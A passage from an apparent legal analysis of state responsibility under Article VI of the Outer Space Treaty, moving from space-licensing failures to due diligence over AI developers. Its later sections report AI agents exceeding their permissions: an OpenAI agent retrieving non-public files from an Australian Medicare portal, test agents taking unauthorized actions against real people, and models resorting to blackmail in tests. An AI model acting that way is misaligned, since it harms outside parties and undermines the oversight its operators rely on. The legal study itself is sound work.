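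The act had not become law by late November 2026. When ministers debated it in December 2025, they supported its aims but wanted it simplified, according to the European Parliament's *EU space law* page. Denmark and then Cyprus each produced a compromise text while holding the Council's rotating presidency. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* lists issues still open that month, including scope, governance and the treatment of dual-use (civilian and military) activities. On 29 May the ministers decided that the text was not ready and passed it to the Irish presidency, according to de Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*.

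Governments and the European Commission disagree about how far the proposed EU Space Act should apply to dual-use satellites. Governments want to keep control of their military systems. Andrius Kubilius, the EU commissioner for space, replied that a dual-use satellite is as likely to collide or leave debris as any other and should meet the same technical standards. Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act* reports that he hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026. He is right about debris. Article VI has no military exemption, though it leaves governments free to supervise military satellites by other means.

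The European Parliament's industry committee approved its version of the EU Space Act on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*. The committee wants lighter rules for smaller companies and would exempt them from calculating the environmental footprint of their missions. Elena Donazzan, who is steering the bill through Parliament, said the committee tried to halve authorization times and removed a planned environmental certificate, according to Key4biz's *Eu Space Act, ok dalla Commissione Itre dell’Europarlamento*.

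One of the committee's changes is hard to reconcile with Article VI. The law firm WH Partners explains in *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) that certain applications could count as approved if the authority missed its deadline, subject to exceptions. A company could then fly a mission that no one had decided was acceptable. A government could argue that it had authorized such missions in advance by accepting the rule, but that is weak authorization for an activity the state may have to answer for, and the exceptions will need to cover anything hazardous.

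The act would also apply to foreign companies that want to do business in Europe. Companies from countries with comparable rules could get easier access through an "equivalence decision". The committee would limit these decisions to four years, with one extra year possible, and require access for European companies in return. This could discourage flags of convenience, because a company licensed by a lenient state would still have to meet European standards to sell in Europe.

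American officials object to the EU's new space law. UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law* (2026) relays an account by four unnamed EU diplomats of a meeting in Brussels on the day of the vote, where a delegation of about a dozen Americans met European negotiators. The Americans said that US law did not apply abroad as the EU law would, and that it imposed no safety or resilience rules on Arianespace, even though Amazon buys launches from the company. They also doubted that an equivalence decision was possible. The diplomats disagreed about how the meeting had gone, and some found the Americans condescending.

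In November 2025 a member of the European Parliament expected a first vote on the EU Space Act by the following June and final adoption in 2027, according to ISS Tracker's *European Parliament member sees support for EU Space Act there*. A Commission official expected the rules to apply around the end of the decade. The committee vote came about five months later than the member expected, so adoption in 2027 now looks optimistic. Member states would still need authorities to license and supervise companies, because the duty under Article VI belongs to them and the EU has not joined the treaty. Malta is drafting its own space activities act and will have to fit it to European rules that are not yet final.

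## What happened when supervision failed or was challenged

A licensing law works only if companies tell the regulator what they plan to do and follow its decision. In 2018 an American start-up launched satellites that its regulator had refused to license, and in 2019 an American foundation sent animals to the Moon without declaring them. In both cases the authorities found out afterwards. Other governments have seldom complained about such lapses.

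### Swarm launches after a refusal

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to relay data through a network of tiny satellites. In April 2017 it asked the FCC for an experimental licence for the first four, called SpaceBEEs, each 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. *BEEs in Space* (Wagner 2018) reports that the FCC refused on 12 December because it doubted that the American tracking network could follow such small objects well enough for other operators to avoid them. An Indian rocket carried the SpaceBEEs into orbit anyway on 12 January 2018. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without any regulator's authorization.

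The rocket was due to fly in September 2017, before the FCC had decided, but an Indian launch failure that August delayed it, according to an article on Mondaq. Swarm had booked its place with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, through an American broker called Spaceflight. Spaceflight told Quartz that satellite owners had to get their own licences and that it would not knowingly launch a customer the FCC had turned down. Antrix also relied on its contract, which made the customer responsible for clearances. The Mondaq article suggests that India could have checked for itself, because governments have to notify the International Telecommunication Union of the frequencies that small satellites use. It would have been a warning if the United States had sent no notification for the SpaceBEEs.

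The United States was plainly a supervising state, since Swarm was an American company working from American territory. Wagner asks whether India was also a supervising state and should have demanded proof of an FCC licence. Under the jurisdiction test, India was a supervising state only for the launch.

The FCC knew that Swarm wanted to launch its SpaceBEE satellites and had just told it not to. India's space agency listed the satellites in its public brochure for the flight. Yet the FCC learned of the launch only in March 2018, according to In Compliance, and then suspended an approval it had since given Swarm for more satellites. There is no record of any foreign government protesting.

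Swarm settled with the FCC in December 2018, agreeing to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. The FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018) records that Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency had discovered it. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the sum was probably too small to deter anyone and expected the bad press to do more (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). GeekWire reported that three redesigned SpaceBEEs had already launched that month with the FCC's approval. In October 2019, less than two years after the unauthorized launch, the agency licensed Swarm's commercial constellation in a *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019).

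Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space*, by a legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues that the United States did not breach Article VI, because it had a licensing system and used it to refuse the mission on safety grounds. In his view, the United States could not be blamed for the company ignoring that refusal. He adds that merely having such small objects in orbit broke no other rule of the treaty, since the FCC had authorized 128 even smaller craft in 2014.

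He is convincing on authorization, because the treaty obliges a state to require permission and the United States did require it. His case on continuing supervision is weaker. Wagner asks whether that duty continues after a refusal. It would be strange if it stopped there, since a regulator has good reason to watch a company that has a booked launch but no licence. A message from the FCC to Antrix would probably have kept the SpaceBEEs on the ground. The FCC seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since in April 2018 it advised launch providers to be ready to remove unauthorized spacecraft from their rockets, according to SpaceNews.

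### Undeclared animals aboard Beresheet

SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, built the lunar lander Beresheet with the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries. SpaceX launched it from Florida in February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon on 11 April. The lander carried the Lunar Library, a disc-sized archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit. That August the foundation's head, Nova Spivack, revealed in *Wired* that the archive contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years in a dried-out state. According to The Space Review, the launch partners had known about the library but apparently not about the tardigrades, which were added late.

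Israel and the United States both had a duty to supervise. SpaceIL was Israeli and ran the mission from Israel, while the foundation, the rocket company and the launch site were all American. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* explains that SpaceIL did not know about the tardigrades, so it could not have told either government about them. According to SpaceWatch.Global, SpaceIL had told the FAA about its hazardous materials and its plans to land, take pictures and measure magnetism.

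The FAA's payload review does consider planetary protection, the effort to keep life from Earth from contaminating other worlds, but Montgomery doubts that it should have done so for Beresheet. In *No Tardigrades Here*, a post on her blog Ground Based Space Matters, she points out that the agency's rules require information about a payload only until it leaves the control of the licensee, which was SpaceX. On that view, the review's scope ended long before Beresheet reached the Moon. This may be right as American law, but Setsuko Aoki, a Japanese space lawyer, writes in Aoki, Jah and Hobe's *Authorization of Space Activities* that a state is responsible for its private operators' wrongful acts regardless of its national law.

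No state is known to have made a claim or asked for consultations, and a breach would have been hard to show. Article IX prohibits "harmful" contamination, and the international scientific guidelines of the time called for lunar missions only to document what they carried, because researchers did not expect anything to grow on the Moon. The foundation had denied both governments the chance to check what the mission carried.

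The Beresheet case resembles the example of microbes smuggled aboard a carefully inspected Moon probe, where the two readings of Article VI lead to different results. If the foundation's cargo had been dangerous, each government could have argued that it had asked reasonable questions and received incomplete answers, a defense under the reading that makes a state responsible only for its own conduct.

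### Dish runs short of fuel

Dish, an American television company, had a licence for EchoStar-7, a satellite launched in 2002 into geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same spot on Earth. Dish had promised to save enough fuel to raise the satellite by at least 300 km at the end of its life. In 2022 it told the FCC that the fuel was running out, and it raised the satellite by only 122 km. That left EchoStar-7 within 200 km of geostationary orbit, in the zone that space agencies try to keep clear. The satellite can no longer be controlled, and nobody has a practical way of moving or refuelling it.

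The United States was the supervising state and knew the disposal plan in detail. The FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, a presentation to the UN's legal subcommittee on outer space, faults Dish for not reserving the fuel and not allowing for errors in measuring it. But by the time Dish reported the problem, the FCC could no longer solve it through supervision, because it would have needed to question the fuel estimates years earlier. In 2023 Dish admitted the violation, paid $150,000, which was about five minutes of its revenue, and agreed to track its propellant better.

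Many countries have satellites in the same orbit, but none is known to have complained. The FCC conceded that one badly placed satellite adds little risk, but warned that the risks accumulate. Each government therefore has little reason to object to a single failure, even though all of them lose if failures become common.

The same presentation describes a 2019 case in which the defence contractor L3Harris paid a $100,000 penalty because its briefcase-sized satellite had transmitted 324 times on frequencies outside its licence, although it had caused no interference. The United States showed these penalties to other governments' lawyers as examples of supervision in practice.

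### Starlink and the Chinese space station

In spring 2021 SpaceX lowered a Starlink satellite from about 555 km to 382 km, close to the altitude of China's new space station. The station moved to avoid it on 1 July. On 21 October the station moved again to avoid a second Starlink satellite, whose path Chinese controllers could not predict because it was manoeuvring continuously. China's mission to the United Nations in Vienna reported both encounters in *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2021), a note dated 3 December.

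China based its note on Article V, which requires states to report phenomena in space that could endanger astronauts. At the end of the note, China quoted the first sentence of Article VI and asked the Secretary-General to bring that sentence to the attention of every party to the treaty. China did not accuse the United States of a breach in the note or request compensation or consultations. Its foreign ministry was blunter in public on 28 December, when it accused the United States of ignoring its international treaty obligations, according to AFP's *China slams US after space station 'close encounters' with Musk's satellites* (2021).

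The US mission to the United Nations replied in a *note verbale* of 28 January 2022. It said that the US military, which screens active satellites for possible collisions, had sent no emergency warning because it had not found a high probability of collision in either case. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact the military or the satellites' operator before raising the matter with the United Nations.

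The reply did not mention Article VI. The United States said that it met its treaty obligations, and FLYING's *U.S. Responds to China's Complaints Over Starlink Satellites* quotes its commitment to rules-based space activities by both governments and private companies. It neither accepted nor denied that it was responsible for Starlink. Global Times' *US denial of SpaceX satellites' close encounters endangering China's crewed space station* (2022) reported that a Chinese spokesman called this "shirking responsibility" on 10 February. Breaking Defense (2022) pointed out that the UN office that received the notes has no official role in mediating such disputes. No formal proceedings followed.

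The Space Review's *China says Elon Musk's Starlink is "phenomenal"*, a critique of the Chinese note, asks why China relied on the article about astronauts when Article IX requires due regard for other countries' interests. The question is fair, because the article about astronauts refers to "phenomena", an odd word for a working satellite. The essay also argues that China knew the satellites' orbits before it sent up a crew, because both were on the UN register. This argument is weaker. The first satellite had dropped by more than 170 km since mid-May, and the second was changing course as it approached, so old registration data would have been of little use to the station's controllers.

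Nobody outside the two governments could settle who was right, because the treaty sets no minimum distance between spacecraft. China considered the risk great enough to move its station, while the United States assessed it against its own threshold for emergency warnings.

### Falling debris in 2025

On 16 January 2025 SpaceX's Starship rocket broke up during a test flight from Texas and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean. The FAA, which had licensed the flight, had planned for such a failure and diverted aircraft while the pieces fell. It later confirmed a report of minor damage to a car. The agency required an investigation but allowed the next Starship to fly before the investigation was complete, and on 6 March that rocket broke up too, dropping debris near the Bahamas. In May, British officials asked the US government to consider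 a different launch site or route. The FAA approved the following flight with a much larger hazard zone.

Poland had a similar experience with a different SpaceX rocket. After a Starlink launch from California on 1 February, the upper stage of a Falcon 9 failed to fire its engine for a controlled descent. Tracking data showed more than two weeks in advance that the stage would fall, but not where. It came down over western Poland on 19 February, and a scorched tank landed on the grounds of a warehouse near Poznań. Nobody was hurt. The next month, the Polish government dismissed the head of its space agency after a quarrel over how the agency had passed on warnings.

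The law on compensation was unusually clear in both incidents. The United States was absolutely liable as the launching state, even for Starship's incomplete flight, because the Liability Convention also covers attempted launches. Yet in the months that followed, neither Britain nor Poland announced a claim under the Convention or publicly accused the United States of breaching Article VI. Britain asked the United States, as the licensing government, to impose stricter conditions on a company. This was in effect a request for closer supervision, but Britain treated it as a safety matter between allies.

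Mexico came closer to a legal confrontation in June 2025, after another Starship exploded on a test stand near the border. President Claudia Sheinbaum said her government was examining which international laws SpaceX's debris and pollution had violated, and that it might sue. That case would have been harder to bring under the space treaties because the rocket was undergoing a ground test, not an attempted launch.

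### Cosmos 954 and the record of formal claims

Lawyers usually cite only one formal claim under the Liability Convention, and it did not involve a private company. The claim arose after Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive fragments across a large area of tundra. Canadian and American teams searched for the fragments for months.

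Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the operation and claimed about C$6 million of that in January 1979. It based the claim on the Convention and on general principles of international law, and complained that the debris had violated its sovereignty. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full settlement, without admitting liability. The two governments never set up a claims commission, so no one ruled on whether the cost of a clean-up counts as damage under the Convention, which mentions only death, injury and harm to property.

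Canada recovered less than a quarter of what it had spent, even though its claim was strong. It did not have to prove fault, there was no doubt about who owned the satellite, and the cost was large enough to be worth pursuing. A country with a smaller loss, such as a damaged warehouse, would have much less to gain from a claim.

Claims over collisions in orbit are even less likely to succeed. In February 2009 a dead Russian military satellite struck a working satellite owned by Iridium, an American telephone company, producing about two thousand pieces of debris large enough to track. Neither government filed a claim. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, explains that a claimant cannot realistically prove fault without an agreed standard of care in space.

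No international court or tribunal has held a state responsible under Article VI. The Outer Space Treaty gives no court power over disputes about it, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China and Russia have not given theirs. Arbitrators have ruled on disputes over satellite businesses, but under rules other than the Outer Space Treaty. For example, after Antrix cancelled a contract with the Indian company Devas in 2011, foreign investors won awards against India under investment treaties.

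### Why governments rarely invoke the rule

Supporters of the treaty can argue that there are few cases on record because licensing stops most harm before it happens. The FCC spotted the tracking problem with the SpaceBEEs before they flew, and private companies now operate thousands of satellites with few known breaches. When something goes wrong, the regulator can punish the company at home, so other governments have less reason to complain.

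This explains the absence of reckless missions better than it explains the silence about actual failures. The FCC discovered the SpaceBEEs two months after launch, the tardigrades became known because Spivack chose to talk about them, and Dish reported its own fuel shortage. Moriba Jah, an American expert on tracking objects in orbit, argues in Aoki and colleagues' collection that governments authorize missions quite well but that none can fully supervise them on a continuous basis. He would refuse permission to any company that did not hand over the data needed to monitor it. If he is right, some breaches go unnoticed, so the shortage of complaints is poor evidence that companies are complying.

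The other explanation is that states hold back because they fear setting a precedent. A government that accuses another of breaching Article VI can expect others to use the same argument against its own companies and rockets. China's note fits this explanation well, since it quoted the rule without alleging a breach. Seven months earlier, China had faced criticism when a large rocket stage fell uncontrolled into the Indian Ocean, and it was planning its own satellite constellations. The American reply also fits, because other states could have cited an open acceptance of responsibility for Starlink against the United States after the next near miss.

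But this evidence is circumstantial. China may have avoided alleging a breach because it could not prove one, and the Americans may have seen no need to discuss a rule that nobody had accused them of breaking. No government has said publicly that it kept quiet for fear of the precedent. The theory fits Poland particularly badly. Poland launches no satellites from its own soil and owns few, so it had little to fear from a strict rule.

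A simpler explanation, that a formal claim was not worth the trouble, fits more of these cases. The damage was slight or non-existent, companies could pay for repairs directly, and Britain and Poland had more at stake in their relations with the United States than a car or a warehouse. Fear of precedent probably matters more between rivals with large fleets, where a legal argument about one satellite could affect thousands. The Cosmos claim is consistent with this, since Canada faced a bill in the millions, was not allied with the Soviet Union, and had few satellites of its own that a precedent could affect.

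## What international law already requires of states that host AI developers

Software already makes many of the steering decisions aboard satellites, including Starlink's automatic collision avoidance. Article VI applies to these satellites as it does to any others, but it is less clear whether it also covers the company that wrote the software. Article VI does not apply on the ground, where nearly all AI developers work. A foreign government that wanted to hold a developer's home state responsible would have to rely on older, more general rules about cross-border harm.

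### AI aboard spacecraft

Stefan-Michael Wedenig, who directs McGill University's Institute of Air and Space Law, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that Article VI makes a software developer's state responsible if the company made the software for use in space. He assumes the attribution reading, so he has to show only that writing the software is both an activity in outer space and a national one.

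On the first point, he says space lawyers seem to agree that work done on Earth counts if it is primarily and intentionally directed toward space. Software written specially for spacecraft fits that description. The work is national because the state has jurisdiction and control over a developer on its territory. He adds that no other state could effectively authorize and supervise that developer.

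Suppose a Canadian company writes docking software for a servicing craft that a Japanese company operates. In Wedenig's view, Canada would have to license the Canadian company and would be responsible for the software if the craft's operation violated the treaty. He notes that a team spread over several countries could make several states responsible, but leaves that problem for later work.

The obvious objection is that someone writing code in an office is not active in outer space. Even the easier case of a person on Earth who controls a satellite remotely is unsettled, according to a 2018 paper by the American lawyer George Anthony Long for the International Institute of Space Law, *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*. Long wrote that nobody had resolved whether the phrase "national activities in outer space" covers that person. He favoured a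 broad reading, and cited Cheng's view that the phrase includes associated activities before and after the events in space. But he also cited a narrower test, which covers work on the ground only if it relates directly to something happening in space at the same time. That test covers an operator at a console but not a programmer who finished the code two years before launch.

Wedenig's test also covers too much. A factory that makes fuel valves for satellites directs its work toward space just as deliberately, yet national space laws require licenses for launching and operating, not for making parts. He could answer that AI, unlike a valve, keeps making choices after delivery. That is a good reason to examine the software, but the operator's state can do so by refusing to license a craft until the operator shows how the software was tested.

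Even if Wedenig is right, his argument does not extend to frontier AI developers. It covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one type of problem, and only if the developer intended the software mainly for space activities. A satellite company might adapt a general-purpose model to plan its manoeuvres, but the model's developer built it for millions of users on the ground.

Long was more concerned about collisions. Liability in orbit depends on fault, and he argued that a decision by a machine that has learned from experience is not the fault of any person. He considered relying on the registering state's control under Article VIII, but thought states could avoid this by not registering their intelligent spacecraft. He overlooked the Registration Convention, which requires its parties to register what they launch into orbit. He concluded that Article VI was the best basis for a claim,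 and inferred from its words on supervision that people must oversee or approve at least some of the machine's decisions.

The gap in liability is probably smaller than Long feared. An operator that installs untested software, or ignores warnings about it, is at fault in the ordinary sense. Long did not want the mere decision to use AI to create liability, because that would hold back the technology, but a rule against careless use would not.

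Space lawyers have no common position on these questions. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a study of AI in space by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, includes a section on Article VI. However, the institute's president introduced the study as a contribution to the discussion, not as a formal position.

### Data centres in orbit

The objection about office work is much weaker if the AI itself runs in space. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and a few days later it acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. Google plans to put two test satellites carrying its AI chips into orbit by early 2027. Starcloud, one of the four companies in the American certification pilot, launched a satellite with an Nvidia data-centre processor in November 2025 and ran a small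 language model on it. The main attraction of putting data centres in orbit is near-constant sunlight for power.

Each of these satellites needs authorization and continuing supervision, like any other private spacecraft. Whether the computing aboard is also a national activity in outer space is a new question. A government supervises the company that runs a communications satellite, but nobody thinks that each person who makes a call through it is active in space. A customer who rents computing time in orbit is in much the same position as the caller. A developer that trains and runs its own model on its own satellites is in a different position because it is the operator. Its government could not easily claim that supervision covers the solar panels and the radio but not the computing the satellites were built to do.

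Article III applies international law in general to activities in space, so the attribution reading could have odd consequences. If an American company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a foreign ministry's computers from orbit, the United States could be responsible for the intrusion as its own act, but it would not be if the agent ran in Texas. Nobody in 1967 intended this difference, and a developer could avoid triggering that responsibility by keeping its riskiest work on the ground.

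Governments will more likely treat orbital data centres as space hardware and regulate their collision risk, debris and radio frequencies. The Liability Convention would not help the ministry much either, because copying files probably does not count as damage.

### Harm that crosses a border

For AI developers that operate on Earth rather than in space, the basic rule is that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

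The court would not presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they were in its waters, but it allowed Britain to prove knowledge by inference because Albania controlled the direct evidence. A country harmed by a foreign AI system would also have trouble getting direct evidence, because the records of what the system did and what officials knew about it would mostly be abroad.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration arose after sulphur dioxide from a private Canadian company's smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It ordered controls on the smelter's operation as well as compensation. But the two governments had agreed to the arbitration, and Canada had already agreed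 to pay for earlier damage. The tribunal also drew on American domestic cases, and its rule mentioned only fumes, though later lawyers turned the ruling into a broader principle.

### Regulating private companies

The 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining gave more detail on what a government must do about a company. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and that state has a responsibility "to ensure" that the company follows the rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, had sponsored a company and worried that it could not afford the consequences of an accident. That concern led to the request for an opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

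The chamber decided that "to ensure" meant due diligence, which requires the state to use adequate means and its best efforts. The state needs laws and a way to enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. The standard is higher for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. A state that meets it is not liable for damage the company causes, even if the company cannot pay. The chamber acknowledged that this could leave victims uncompensated.

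The chamber applied the same standard to rich and poor sponsoring states, because companies might otherwise gather in lenient countries. That reasoning would apply to AI developers too, but the duty came from a treaty the sponsoring states had joined, and no comparable treaty makes states sponsor AI companies. The opinion therefore mainly helps explain what due diligence involves where the duty already exists.

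In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that customary law requires every state to exercise due diligence by using the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction, although the court did not attribute those emissions to the state itself. The court also said that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may put a state in breach.

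This is the best authority for the view that general law can require a government to regulate an industry. A lawyer could argue that a state that hosts frontier AI developers and helps them obtain land and electricity has a similar duty to control the danger those developers create for other countries. But the court applied a customary rule on environmental harm, supported by decades of treaties and by scientific reports that governments had approved line by line. Governments have no agreed account of the dangers of AI. The UN has only recently created a scientific panel of 40 experts on the subject, according to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together.

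The same article says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. According to the article, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to governments. The qualifier "arguably" is warranted because neither the court nor the seabed chamber has considered AI.

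### Knowledge, capacity and reasonable measures

The test in these cases is fairly consistent. A state breaches a duty of due diligence if it knew of a risk or should have foreseen it, had the capacity to act, and failed to take reasonable measures. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia, for example, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the genocide at Srebrenica to Serbia, but found that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the killers, should have known of the serious risk and did nothing. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the court warned against treating its findings as a general rule for every duty to prevent.

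Foreseeability is the hardest part of the test to apply to AI, because developers cannot always predict what their systems will do. The article on Just Security notes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper on automated defence systems, claims that due diligence depends on identifiable human intent. However, *Corfu Channel* suggests that intent need not be identified, since the court held Albania responsible because it knew about the mines, without establishing who laid them or why.

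Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that opaque systems make it more important to judge foreseeability objectively. On his view, if a state uses an AI cyber tool without adequate testing or safeguards, harm from predictable behaviour is foreseeable even if nobody can reconstruct the machine's particular decision. Marques is writing about tools that states themselves deploy. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes agents that refuse to breach chosen treaties, also concerns state-deployed tools and expressly leaves private actors aside. But Marques's point about foreseeability applies equally to a regulator, because a government can know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions without knowing which website one will enter next.

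Capacity is easier to show, at least for the United States. In 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in practice this disabled the models for all customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A government able to do that cannot plausibly say its AI companies are beyond its control. It might still lack the staff or legal powers to inspect what they do internally, but under international law, a state cannot use gaps in its domestic law as an excuse.

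What counts as reasonable depends on the danger and on how much control the state has. In its abstract, *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on cloud providers, suggests weighing the severity and likelihood of the harm, knowledge of the risk, control over the infrastructure and the means available. A government could then require providers to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk uses and sometimes cut off access. The paper proposes such rules as a way for a state to carry out its own duty, where it has one, and does not claim that international law binds the providers directly.

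Official guidance can also help establish a standard. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three American agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent goes significantly beyond its task or its human oversight without being told to. The op-ed also describes British government tests in which agents took unauthorized action against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs, though the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. A government that has published precautions against a danger cannot easily claim later that the danger was unforeseeable, but it could still argue that voluntary practices were a reasonable first step.

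Lawyers have not agreed on how demanding due diligence is outside fields such as environmental law. In 2024 Penelope Ridings, a member of the International Law Commission, proposed that the Commission study due diligence across international law.

### The dispute over cyberspace

AI agents affect foreign countries mostly through computer networks, where states disagree about whether they have a binding duty of due diligence. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts through information technology. France, Germany and Japan have since said that a binding duty exists. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have said that it does not, or that state practice has not yet established one, and the United States has not accepted it as binding.

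Supporters can reasonably ask why the general rule in *Corfu Channel* should not apply to computer networks, since the court did not limit it to mines or the sea. The sceptics' best reply is that governments wrote "should" and "voluntary" into the 2015 text when they could have restated the existing law. Caution on both sides is understandable, because a strict duty would make a country responsible for every hacker it failed to notice.

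Even supporters of a due diligence duty mostly have a narrow one in mind. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, treats due diligence as binding but would apply it only to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. The group thought a state had to stop an operation it knew about, but most members rejected a general duty to take preventive measures against future ones. A duty to stop known operations would be of limited use against an AI agent, which can finish an operation before any official hears of it. The seabed and climate opinions do require prevention, so the scope of a state's duty depends largely on whether a court would treat an AI developer more like a mining company or more like a computer network that someone else has misused.

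Another difficulty is that the 2015 norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", and a private company does not commit one by breaking into a computer, since most of international law binds only states. The *Tallinn Manual* avoids this problem by testing whether the act would have been wrongful if the state had done it. The result then depends on which intrusions international law prohibits between states, and governments disagree about that too.

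### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty deals directly with private AI companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each state that joins must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose of protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state must also declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations to these actors or take other measures.

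The convention is much weaker than Article VI. It does not make a state responsible for a company's conduct or require a licence, and it leaves the choice of measures largely to each government. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some of the most worrying behaviour by AI agents has happened during training and testing, so whether the convention covers such behaviour would depend largely on that exception.

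The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members, and did not have them at the end of 2025. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to join, but this obligation is much weaker than a duty to supervise companies.

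### An American agent in an Australian government portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public files from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

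OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Officials noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's report, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

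Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government is not known to have made a legal claim against the United States, and any such claim would have been weak.

Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, the agent's conduct is not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, nothing suggests that American officials instructed or controlled the agent, and the United States has not adopted the breach as its own. A federal licence for OpenAI would not have changed this result.

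**Due diligence.** Australia's published view of international law in cyberspace is that a state aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it, if it can. The claim fails that test because there is no evidence that the American government knew about the agent in June. If officials had learned of the breach in August and kept quiet, Australia could have compared their silence to Albania's failure to warn ships about the minefield in the Corfu Channel case.

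A broader test would be whether the United States should have foreseen this kind of incident. The general danger was already known, since Anthropic had reported that its models resorted to blackmail in tests. But most of the public evidence of agents breaking into real systems appeared after June. The British test results came out in August, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations around the world of incidents involving its agents. A similar breach in 2027 would be much harder to call unforeseeable.

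To show that it took reasonable measures, the United States could point to a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report certain critical incidents. International law treats the acts of a federal state's constituent parts as the state's own, so California's efforts would help. But the law mainly addresses catastrophic risks and incidents that kill or injure people, so it probably did not cover a few files on a statistics portal.

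The claim is weakest on harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", which is far less than the serious injury in *Trail Smelter*. Australia could argue instead that any unauthorized entry into a government computer violates its sovereignty, even if it does no damage. Some states hold that view, but according to an essay on Lawfare, Britain and the United States resist it because such a rule would also restrict their own intelligence agencies.

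Suppose Australia and the United States had joined a treaty that applied Article VI's wording to AI and prohibited agents from entering foreign government systems without permission. The agent's work would clearly be a national activity of the United States, where OpenAI is incorporated and has its main offices. On the attribution reading, Australia would only need to show that the agent had entered the portal, which OpenAI has admitted. The United States would be responsible no matter how small the damage was or how careful its regulators had been. On the own-conduct reading, the United States would also be in breach, because no federal law required OpenAI to get authorization before running the agent.

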